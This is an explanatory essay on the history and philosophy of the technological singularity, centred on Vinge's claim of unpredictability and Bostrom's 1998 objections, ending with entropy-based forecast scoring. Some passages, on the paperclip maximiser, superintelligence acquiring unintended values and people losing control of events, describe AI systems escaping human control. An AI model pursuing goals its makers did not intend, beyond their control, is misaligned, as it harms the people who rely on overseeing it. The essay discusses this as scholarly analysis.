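# Must the singularity be unpredictable? Discontinuity, prediction and the definition of the term

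## What is the singularity, and why was it said to be unpredictable?

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history that technology brings about, usually by producing minds more capable than human ones. A mind that far surpasses human beings in nearly all intellectual work is called a superintelligence. People who talk about the singularity generally mean a discontinuity, a break between what came before and what comes after, either in some measured quantity or in the way human affairs are organised. Many also mean that nobody living before the singularity can foresee anything about the world after it. Since the 1990s, people have disagreed about whether this unpredictability is part of the word's meaning or only something that might accompany the break.

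### Von Neumann's remark

The usual starting point is a secondhand report of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing. After he died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), in which he recalled their conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. The two men had the impression that humanity was heading towards "some essential singularity" in its history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

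Von Neumann was claiming that the present form of human affairs would end, and Ulam does not report him as adding that the next form would be unknowable. A farmer whose valley is about to become a reservoir can be sure that village life there will end, and he may also know what will replace it if he has seen the drawings for the dam. The context in the obituary also suggests that von Neumann was talking about a change in what people do and care about. Just before the remark, Ulam quotes his worry that people might lose interest in science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

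The exact wording deserves limited weight. It is a single sentence paraphrasing an undated conversation, and Ulam (1957) had told Robert Oppenheimer in a covering letter that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Nothing in the obituary suggests that Ulam or von Neumann meant "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense, which could suggest unpredictability because it refers to a point near which a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often.

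Von Neumann stated his views on prediction separately. In *Of Historical Note*, an excerpt from an article for *Fortune* magazine, he held that the social and political effects of new technology "are not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong (von Neumann, 1955). He based this on experience with technological changes smaller than the ones then expected, so the claim is about technology in general and does not involve a singularity. He was also a keen forecaster. Ulam remembered most of his guesses about the run-up to the Second World War as "amazingly correct", but his fear of another calamity straight after the war as wrong.

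### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

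Good said little about prediction. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what design principles the later machines would come up with. These are modest admissions of ignorance, and he made neither of them part of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence and emphasized our ignorance of what would follow. He had met this difficulty early in his own writing. When he tried to sell a story about a human being with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a note saying, in effect, that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

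Vinge first put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will have reached a kind of singularity, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He complained that this already made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He said that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview he explained that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". He also credited von Neumann with the view that technological progress would make the situation unknowable, which is more than Ulam's sentence supports.

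The full statement came ten years after *Omni*, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He listed four ways in which it could happen:

- computers that "wake up"
- large networks that do so together with their users
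- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

He would be surprised, he added, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's argument for a break rests on speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that if people build something that runs such experiments much faster still, the new regime will differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Progress would speed up and would include creating even more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. He called this event the Singularity and described it as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

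The two phrases people most often remember, "opaque wall" and "unknowable", both appear in this 1993 essay, some way after that description, in a passage about science-fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, "felt an opaque wall across the future" and found that their most careful extrapolations ended in "the unknowable ... soon". Vinge was reporting what happened to novelists when they plotted their books. He evidently stood by the report, since both phrases remain in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes from 2003.

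Vinge's essay gives some support both for and against treating unpredictability as part of the definition of the Singularity. He named the "essence" of the Singularity twice, once as superhumanity, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches, and once as the intellectual runaway. He did not name unpredictability either time. But he also wrote of discarding old models, and he warned that the event might come as "a great surprise and a greater unknown". He had "only analogies" to offer for what would happen a month or two afterwards.

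But he then used the analogies. He thought that human extinction was one possibility, and that a post-human world might keep human-equivalent minds for menial jobs inside larger systems. He also gave advice on how to guess well, which would have been useless if he had believed strictly in an opaque wall. He argued that a human-level mind running very fast would be only "weakly" superhuman, just as a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Our best guesses, he thought, would come from thinking about "strong" superhumanity, a difference in kind.

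### Two borrowed images

The word "singularity" evokes two ideas, one from mathematics and one from the physics of black holes, that match less closely than popular accounts imply.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The formula 1/x gives 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but it has no value when x is 0. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The absolute value of x, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, has an ordinary value at 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1 and is undefined at the corner. Both formulas still work on the far side of 0, so these singularities don't prevent a mathematician who knows the function from calculating its values beyond them.

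The image of a wall comes from astronomy. Brand (1999) explains the physics in *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation. A dying star above a certain mass collapses until not even light can escape. The event horizon is the boundary past which nothing gets out, and the singularity is a point of extreme density at the centre. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

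An observer outside the event horizon cannot see past it, because light from inside never reaches her. No law of physics fails there, so she can still use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to calculate much of what a traveller would meet after crossing. At the singularity, the theory breaks down for both her and the traveller. Applied to history, the horizon would mean a future that is hidden from us at present, even if it is orderly to the people living in it, while the singularity would mean a future to which our present rules do not apply.

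Writers on the technological singularity have tended to conflate a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. In *Omni*, Vinge called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which locates the singularity correctly but gives it the horizon's property of hiding things. Brand distinguished the two, then wrote that people treat whatever lies "beyond the imagined event horizon" as unknowable. A press description that appears in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* puts the singularity at "the edge of a black hole", where a physicist would put the horizon.

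The limit to foresight is better described by a separate term from the literature, "prediction horizon", which means the point in time past which a given observer's forecasts are no longer informative. The horizon depends on who is forecasting and with what tools.

In 1998 Vinge explained that he had meant the term partly to convey a wall or prediction horizon. He was drawing an analogy with the singularities of general relativity and, underlying those, the singularities of mathematical modelling, where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He had never claimed that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested this.

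That explanation is milder than the image of the wall. If we need a more complicated description, presumably one exists, even if nobody has it yet. The simple rule that more heat means a higher temperature stops working when water boils, for example, but any cook can say in advance at what point that will happen. Vinge did not entirely give up the stronger idea, though. His slides for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), separate the two analogies. He took from mathematics the loss of some regularity, again without infinities, and from physics a profound change of rules, after which things are "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

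### The exchange of 1998

Vinge gave his explanation in reply to critics whom the economist Robin Hanson had brought together. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's concept. Thirteen took part, including the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. The physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Good were invited but did not take part. Vinge replied to each of the thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

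Vinge's earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a mind equal to a human's, but these commenters objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson's hope of a focused debate did not last. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a message of 16 September in which Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continuing technical progress, and that the progress it made would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson answered within the hour, "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a specific concept, when Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This was a little unfair, because Vinge's second point concerned how well people could understand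 the changes and not how big they would be. But Hanson had identified a real problem, which was that the participants were using one word for several different ideas. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had already distinguished three meanings of "singularity" in his comment, and he wanted to keep the one he labelled Unpredictability out of the definition.

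## What did Bostrom say about unpredictability in 1998?

The year before he commented on Vinge, Nick Bostrom proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction" in *Predictions from philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997). He thought that rapid technological progress was making many empirical questions urgent and that philosophers could help to answer some of them. His 1998 comment takes up about two pages in the reprint by Brin, Broderick, Bostrom and colleagues (2013), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He agreed with much of what Vinge had written and, like Vinge, regarded the singularity as one of the more likely scenarios but not a certainty. He disagreed with Vinge on how much we can know about what comes afterwards.

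### Three meanings and a verbal question

Bostrom began by observing that different authors use "the singularity" for different things, and that sometimes a single author does so on different occasions. He listed three meanings and gave each a label:

- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence
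- **Unpredictability**, or "prediction horizon": a point after which "we can predict nothing", with a possible exception for what follows directly from physics

The last item describes a usage that Bostrom wanted to discourage, but it is worded so bluntly that people sometimes cite him as if he had defined the singularity that way himself. Later in the comment he writes that he is "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would hold even if Verticality and Superintelligence did, and that it is "unfortunate that some people have made Unpredictability a defining feature" of the singularity.

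Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether Vinge meant all three as parts of the definition. If technology sped up enormously and superhuman machines arrived, but people had foreseen much of what followed, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Both answers describe the same events, and Bostrom called the choice between them "a purely verbal question", useful to settle only so that people don't talk past one another.

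Even so, he evidently thought the choice of words had effects, because he added that making Unpredictability part of the definition "really does tend to create a mental block". These views are consistent, because a definition can affect whether anyone thinks about what will happen after superhuman machines arrive, even though it cannot change what will happen.

In the same comment, Bostrom considers two scenarios and decides whether each is a singularity by how abruptly the world changes, which is a test of discontinuity. In the first, people develop mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. He thinks progress would be very fast by today's standards, but there would be no singularity, because designing complex machines would still be hard and it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. In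 the second, people develop superintelligence but no nanotechnology. There might still be a singularity, because important features of the world could become radically different in a very short time, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. He doesn't ask in either case how much anyone could have foreseen.

### Colonisation and competition

Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means both that we know little about the world after the singularity and that nobody could come to know more. One sound prediction is enough to refute it, so Bostrom didn't need a detailed forecast. He gave two examples of things he thought we could predict "with a reasonable degree of confidence", and then suggested, more tentatively, a way to predict a great deal more.

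In one of his examples, Bostrom expected the superintelligence that came out of the singularity to start a spherical wave of colonisation, spreading at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This put him at odds with Vinge over the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. Vinge had suggested that they might be so weird that we have no way of interacting with them. Bostrom thought they would expand however weird they were, so their weirdness would not hide them. At half the speed of light, a wave would cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in some 200,000 years, and the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If the prediction holds for superintelligences in general, then probably none has arisen in our galaxy so far, except perhaps very recently. Someone who is convinced that many have arisen should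 treat the lack of any sign of them as evidence against the prediction.

The prediction combines a speed limit on the wave with a premise that someone would want to go. The speed limit comes from physics, for which Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability already makes an exception. No law of physics implies the premise about motive, so the example counts against Unpredictability only because of that premise, which is also the weakest part of the prediction. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has a use for every star it can reach, but an agent might instead want only one well-kept garden. Bostrom gave no argument for the premise, and not everyone in the discussion took it as settled. In the selection of messages by Finney and colleagues, Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commenters, says he discovered what will happen at the singularity by flipping a coin, and one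 of his results is that a superintelligence would *not* start growing in all directions.

Bostrom later distinguished between having a capability and using it, which weakens the example. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, humanity or its successors will eventually attain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He thought we might be able to foresee many of these capabilities, partly by working out from established physics what machines are possible. But he warned that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all, and that what decides its use is often hard to predict. By that standard, it is safer to forecast that somebody will be able to colonise the galaxy than that they will.

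Bostrom's other example was a world with several competing, independent agents. He suspected that there might be only one agent, but if there were many, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. For instance, a mind that needs energy will not pay one supplier double what another charges for the same amount, whatever it wants the energy for. This assumes that no agent is so much stronger than the others that it can simply take the energy. Even then, we can predict much more about how the agents would deal with one another than about their goals.

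Max More, another philosopher who commented on Vinge, relied on similar considerations. In the reprint by Brin and colleagues, More argues that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself, so it would have to work largely at their pace. He thought its effects on the world would be continuous even if it appeared suddenly, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If More is right, the economic ties that would let us predict what happens after superintelligence arrives would also make its arrival less of a break, which is awkward for Bostrom. Bostrom's example works best as an argument against Unpredictability if agents can obey familiar economics while changing the world very fast, which is possible, but he didn't argue for it.

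### The track hypothesis

The more ambitious proposal starts from the fact that superintelligences will have makers. Bostrom suggested that we might predict the world after the singularity in much greater detail by working out what those makers will value. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People will create the superintelligences, or will become them, so people should be able to influence what they value.
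2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values. Bostrom thought it a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and take up some worthier goal. That tendency is at most a law of human psychology, he wrote, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology.
3. Advanced technology will give it a great ability to make the world conform to its values.
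4. For each value there is a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom called such a state an attractor.
5. The world will therefore probably settle into one of a fairly small number of attractors. The candidates correspond to the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold at about the time when the first superintelligence appears.

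Under what Bostrom called the track hypothesis, the future contains a number of "tracks", and once events have taken one, they "inexorably" approach its end state. Similarly, we can't predict how a marble dropped onto an egg carton will bounce, but we know it will come to rest in one of the cups, and we can count the cups beforehand.

Bostrom admitted that we might know which value will win and still know little about the result. For example, it may be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, and impossible to imagine what life in such a world would feel like. In this respect he granted Vinge's comparison, that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he denied that this kind of incomprehension prevents useful prediction. Someone without children may have no idea what being a parent is like and still predict correctly that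 his friends will be short of sleep once their baby arrives.

Bostrom saw that the hypothesis depends above all on the makers succeeding in passing on their values. He allowed that a superintelligence might accidentally end up with unintended values, but said that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made", and that without such a mistake it would have its creators' values. He also described a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. His only doubt about its plausibility was that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

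Bostrom gave the mistake a much larger place in his later work. His best-known example is now a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. It resembles the park-bench machine, except that nobody has to choose the outcome. Bostrom told the writer Martin Ford in an interview that the example stands for a wider category of failures, in which people ask a system to do one thing, things perhaps go well at first, and then the system races to a conclusion beyond their control. The owner of the paperclip factory wanted only a sensible number of paperclips. Bostrom had already written in 2007 that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine the future of humanity and whether it has one. Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises him as arguing that advanced AI poses a potentially major existential risk and that governments should regulate its development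 heavily.

Other writers made the same shift. A 2012 blog post, *the singularity overview and framework*, organises the debate around three main theses, called Explosion, Unfriendliness and Inevitability, and unpredictability is not among them. The possibility that Bostrom had dealt with in a few sentences had become one of the three.

If makers cannot be relied on to pass their values on to their machines, the track hypothesis loses its short list of candidate end states, because that list came from looking at what influential people want. The list would have to include every goal that a machine might acquire by accident, and nobody knows how to write that list. The idea that the future will settle into some end state may still survive, since it depends only on a powerful agent with fixed goals.

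The hypothesis has other assumptions that Bostrom passed over quickly. It works most simply if one value prevails, or if agents with different values reach a stable settlement. It also treats values as things to maximise. Some values, such as total pleasure, fit this description, but many people care about things like fair trials and old friendships, and it is not obvious what a universe with the maximum amount of those would be. A forecaster in 1998 would also have had to know roughly who would be influential at an unknown date.

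So the track hypothesis is poor support for any particular forecast. It works better as an objection to Unpredictability, because it offers a possible way the distant outcome could be easier to foresee than the events leading up to it. Anyone who claims we can predict nothing has to explain why that could never be our situation.

### How Vinge replied

Vinge's reply to Bostrom was friendly and conceded a fair amount. He said he preferred to see the singularity as one scenario among several. He agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, but for a different reason from Bostrom's. He thought that our tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

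Of the three meanings, Vinge put Superintelligence before Verticality. He called very fast progress "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he based this view mainly on an analogy with past progress. People were now building devices that could run simulations faster than their own brains could, and he thought the speed-up would look like Verticality compared with the human period. Verticality is then a forecast about the effects of superintelligence, so a slow transition would not rule out a singularity.

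Vinge acknowledged that Bostrom had made a case for the intelligibility of superhumans, but he didn't give up his claim that they would be unknowable. In his reply to Robin Hanson, who argued at greater length that humans can understand minds more capable than their own, Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, although he had no "killer argument" for it and found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He was more confident of a mild version, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. Bostrom could accept the mild version without giving up anything he had said, since his three predictions conflict only with the claim that "we can predict nothing".

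### If we can know nothing, why steer?

Bostrom also objected to Unpredictability on practical grounds. He wrote that people who were convinced of it would have no reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good outcome, because they could not anticipate how their present actions would affect the world afterwards.

Suppose, for example, that someone has to choose between two policies, A and B, and cares only about whether the world after the singularity is good, which she scores as 100, or bad, which she scores as 0. If she thinks A gives a 50% chance of the good world and B gives a 51% chance, their expected scores are 50 and 51. She has a reason to choose B, even though she is about as unsure of the outcome as anyone could be. If she can't detect any difference between the odds under A and B, the expected scores are equal and she no longer has that reason. If she refuses to put any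 odds on the outcome, she has no expected scores to compare.

She can therefore have reasons to act even when the outcome is very uncertain, but she needs at least a rough idea of how the odds differ between the two policies. Under strict Unpredictability she can't have one, because she can know nothing about what happens after the singularity, including the effects her own actions would have then. Bostrom's reasoning is therefore sound against strict Unpredictability.

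The argument doesn't show that Unpredictability is false, however, since our actions could have no foreseeable effects after the singularity, however inconvenient that would be. It does show that nobody can consistently hold that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity and also urge people to prepare for it so that it turns out well. Hanson made a similar charge against Vinge, writing that Vinge clearly didn't believe his own words about an opaque wall, since he admitted to liking "to think about what things would be like afterwards".

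Bostrom's separate complaint about a "mental block" concerns the belief's effect on people who hold it, whether or not it is true. Hanson used the same phrase in his comment. He said that the word "unknowable" had stopped "a great many smart future-oriented people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point", and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. The physicist Michael Nielsen used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for a related habit of saying that anything the laws of physics allow will become possible, and then using this to justify giving up on prediction altogether. He answered that we still have a great deal to learn about what those laws allow. For example, two groups of researchers noticed only in 1982 that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, although they needed only facts that physicists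 had known since the 1920s.

Hanson also borrowed a comparison from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who was another of the commenters. Sandberg had complained that many discussions end with the claim that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as religious believers end them with "It is the Will of God". Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, quotes the remark more fully in his own comment, which shows that Sandberg was objecting to awe at least as much as to modesty about forecasting. Sandberg had distinguished several kinds of singularity, including the "Wall, or Prediction Horizon", after which things get too strange for us to follow, and the "Transcension", in which we turn into something completely different and unknowable. He made the religious comparison about the Transcension, which he thought the most dangerous version because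 it is so overwhelming that people come to see it as destiny and feel helpless.

The evidence for the mental block is a few participants' remarks about other people in their own small circle. They may well have been right about that circle, but nobody counted how many people stopped thinking or checked whether the definition was to blame. Broderick accepted a prediction barrier and went on thinking. He took Vinge to mean "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", and in the next paragraph he called for "hard thinking and public dialogue", warning that people who put off the analysis would lose the chance to keep control. His example suggests that the block comes from the absolute version of the claim, or from the temperament of the people who like it.

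One reply to Bostrom's practical argument is that someone who accepts Unpredictability could still try to delay the singularity. She knows roughly what life before it is like, and if she values that life, she has a reason to prolong it. This is a good reply because it shows that Unpredictability removes only the reasons that depend on what comes afterwards, and leaves reasons about the time before. Someone who is dying, however, might want to hurry the singularity along. A reason to delay is also of little use to people who have no means of doing so. Vinge said in his 2005 talk that there are very good arguments that banning forms of research is "an exercise in futility".

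A related suggestion is to keep our options open, so that we can respond to whatever happens. This still requires some foresight, because it only makes sense if we expect to learn something useful before the options run out. If knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had", as Bostrom put it, then waiting will not provide any. The suggestion works if the prediction horizon moves back as we approach it, but in that case Unpredictability was never strictly true.

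Bostrom pressed a similar point in 2007 against Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had written about the effects of nanotechnology on society. They held that predictability was "irrelevant" to preparing for the future, and that we need knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present and resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that each of these relies on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply later, watching the present helps only if we can infer something from it about what is likely to come next, and judging which institutions will be resilient requires a forecast. He agreed that flexible plans, and policies that work in many different circumstances, are often a good idea. But he thought there might be traps we could avoid only by foreseeing them.

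The futurist David Wood defends two claims that Bostrom's argument seems to make incompatible. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he includes outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee" in his definition of the singularity, and he also says that we have no time to lose in managing the technologies that might lead to it. To show that the claims are compatible, he imagines a terrorist who has connected a powerful nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. The consequences would predictably be devastating, even though nobody could predict when the bomb would go off. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom had already compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, with little idea when it will detonate.

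Wood's bomb shows that we can have urgent reasons to act without knowing when something will happen. It doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, because the people in the story know the most important fact about the outcome, that the explosion would be terrible. They also know what would help, such as cutting the wire. Without this knowledge, they would have only a sealed box that may do something enormous at some point. They would have a reason to find out more, if they can, but no reason yet to cut the wire rather than leave it alone.

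Another of Wood's examples comes closer to strict Unpredictability. He says we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that we cannot currently conceive, so we can be confident that the changes will be profound without being able to say what they will be. If we know only that a change will be large, we know that a lot is at stake, but to have a reason to steer we also need some idea of which outcomes are worse and what makes them more likely. Wood's sense of urgency rests on predictions of this kind. He thinks that human beings could lose control of events, that this would be dangerous, and that acting early would reduce the danger.

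In his response to Hanson, Vinge said, without rebuking his fans, that speculating about superhumans was fun, and that if the transition were slow it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". A slow transition, or "soft takeoff", might take something like a century, while a "hard takeoff" might be over in days. Speculation would matter in a slow transition because people would live alongside early superhuman minds, see which of their guesses had failed, and have time to use the rest. But Vinge didn't expect a slow transition. In a September 1998 message that Finney and colleagues include, he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second. The one route he thought would probably be "very gentle" shared third place. He also said in the message that he liked to speculate about the post-human environment, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business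 doing so".

By 2005 Vinge was giving advice on how to bring about a soft takeoff. He favoured using computers to amplify human intelligence, partly because this might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, so that people could still think about those events and have some control over them. This is steering in Bostrom's sense, and it relies only on the prediction that the transition is likely to go better if people can keep up with it.

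A conditional version of Bostrom's argument survives these replies. If someone has a reason to steer the singularity towards a better outcome, she must think that some present actions change the odds of that outcome in a direction she can at least roughly make out. The conclusion that Unpredictability leaves us with no reason to do anything is too strong, because reasons to delay or hasten the event remain. The argument also fails against people who say only that the future after the singularity will be much harder to predict than the future usually is, because a very small number of predictions can be enough to guide our actions if they are about the right things.

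### Predictability as a matter of degree

In 1998 Bostrom had mostly argued against an absolute claim by giving exceptions. By 2007 he held more generally that "predictability is a matter of degree", and that different aspects of the future are predictable with different degrees of reliability and precision. In his view, the future is to some degree predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have some basis for thinking one outcome more likely than another or for criticising somebody else's probabilities as less reasonable. He placed our situation somewhere in the "vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue.

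He also denied that predictions must get worse the further ahead they reach. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be one hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five. He suggested that the very long-term future of humanity may likewise be relatively easy to predict, because cosmology can tell us something about it. This keeps the most useful idea in the track hypothesis, that we can know where a route ends without knowing the route, but drops the premise about builders and their values. It also makes the image of a wall less apt, because a wall hides everything behind it, whereas Bostrom's observer may be unable to predict the next few decades and still be able to predict something about what follows them.

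In the same paper, Bostrom describes the "singularity hypothesis" as the possibility that humanity passes abruptly into a posthuman condition during a period of extremely rapid growth. In a note, he explains that he uses "singularity" to suggest "extreme abruptness", not to claim that anything becomes infinite or undefined. He does not mention a limit to prediction. In another note, he says that people would have to settle on a less ambiguous definition of the term before they could say anything more definite about the probability of a singularity. He eventually put the term aside instead of settling on such a definition. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, he tells readers that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people sometimes gather under the name of "the singularity".

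## What does it mean to say that nothing can be predicted?

If predictability is a matter of degree, as Bostrom held in 2007, then the claim that the future is "unpredictable" is too vague to check without further explanation. The word, along with "unknowable" and "incomprehensible", covers at least seven different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

| What someone may mean | What would show it false |
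|---|---|
| No forecast does better than treating all the possible futures as equally likely. | Forecasts with uneven odds do better than even odds over many questions. |
| We cannot even think of the possibilities. | The world turns out much as somebody had described it beforehand. |
| We can foresee broad features but no details. | Somebody gets the details right, or the broad forecasts fail too. |
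| Our present models will fail, though people could find better ones. | The old models go on working, or nobody can find a replacement. |
| We can predict what will happen but cannot imagine living through it. | People who live through it confirm that an earlier description got the experience right. |
| We cannot know now. | Somebody alive today makes a sound forecast. |
| Nobody living before the event could ever know, whatever their methods. | Anyone at all manages it before the event, or shows how to. |

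Bostrom's Unpredictability is the claim that we can predict nothing about what follows the singularity and never will be able to. The novelists in Vinge's 1993 essay complained only that they could not think of anything plausible to write.

We can usually forecast some features of the future with confidence but not others. Michael Nielsen expected this to remain true even if machines came to dominate every area in which human superiority had mattered. He argued that we already know some of those machines' limits. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one good reason to think that nobody will ever do it. Computer science supplies other limits. For example, mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve every case of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to work out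 the output of a very large circuit from a short recipe for building it.

Nielsen admitted that such limits are "arguably not so interesting". He wasn't sure whether we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. His physical examples don't count against Bostrom's Unpredictability either, since it exempts physics.

A model can fail without surprising anyone. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge in 1998, remembered calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A boy one metre tall would pass a five-metre giraffe in less than twelve years. Any parent knows that the rule will fail and roughly when, because parents have a better model of how children grow. In one version of his 1993 essay, Vinge called the coming change "a throwing-away of all the human rules".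 If these are rules like the one about the boy's height, losing them would stop forecasters only until somebody found a better model, which might take a week or a thousand years.

The claim about experience is the hardest to test, because only someone who lived in the later world and remembered ours well enough to compare the two could judge it. Bostrom had experience in mind when he granted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

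### Measuring a forecast

Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and considered the future predictable to the extent that we do not give all the possibilities equal probability. He didn't require certainty, since most of what people try to predict is much less certain than tomorrow's sunrise. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning.

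Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of information, makes Nielsen's idea exact. If a forecaster gives each possible future a probability p, the entropy of her forecast is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

To calculate it, she multiplies each probability by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and changes the sign. The answer is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

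Suppose she distinguishes four futures and thinks them equally likely. Each contributes 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, so the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four futures. Now suppose she gives one future a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The likeliest future contributes about 0.36 and each of the others about 0.33, so the entropy is about 1.36 bits. She is still very uncertain, but she is about a third of the way from complete ignorance (2 bits) to certainty (0 bits), so by Nielsen's test she knows something.

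Entropy measures how confident a forecast is, but a confident forecaster can be wrong. To find out whether her odds are any good, we have to compare them with what happens. One common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability she gave to the future that came about. With even odds over four futures, the penalty is always 2 bits. With her odds, it is about 0.5 bits when the favourite comes up and about 3.3 when it doesn't. If her favourites come up 70% of the time, as she expects, her average penalty is 1.36 bits, which is better than even odds. If they come up only 25% of the time, it is about 2.6, and she would have done better to admit that she had no idea and give even odds. The two forecasts do equally well if her favourites come up about 47% of the time.

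There may be only one singularity, but it would settle many questions, such as how many people are alive a year later and who governs them. A forecaster could give odds on all of these in advance and be scored on each.

It is harder to say where the odds should come from, because we have no record of past singularities to count. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a separate blog post, considers the probability that a singularity will happen within a hundred years and breaks it into steps:

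p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A)

Here A is the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence within that time, C is the singularity, and B is a step between them. Someone who assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to the three factors on the right-hand side, for example, must assign the singularity a probability of 0.1. These numbers are still opinions, but other people can dispute them one at a time. A forecaster could treat questions about the world after the singularity in the same way, although every extra step adds another opinion.

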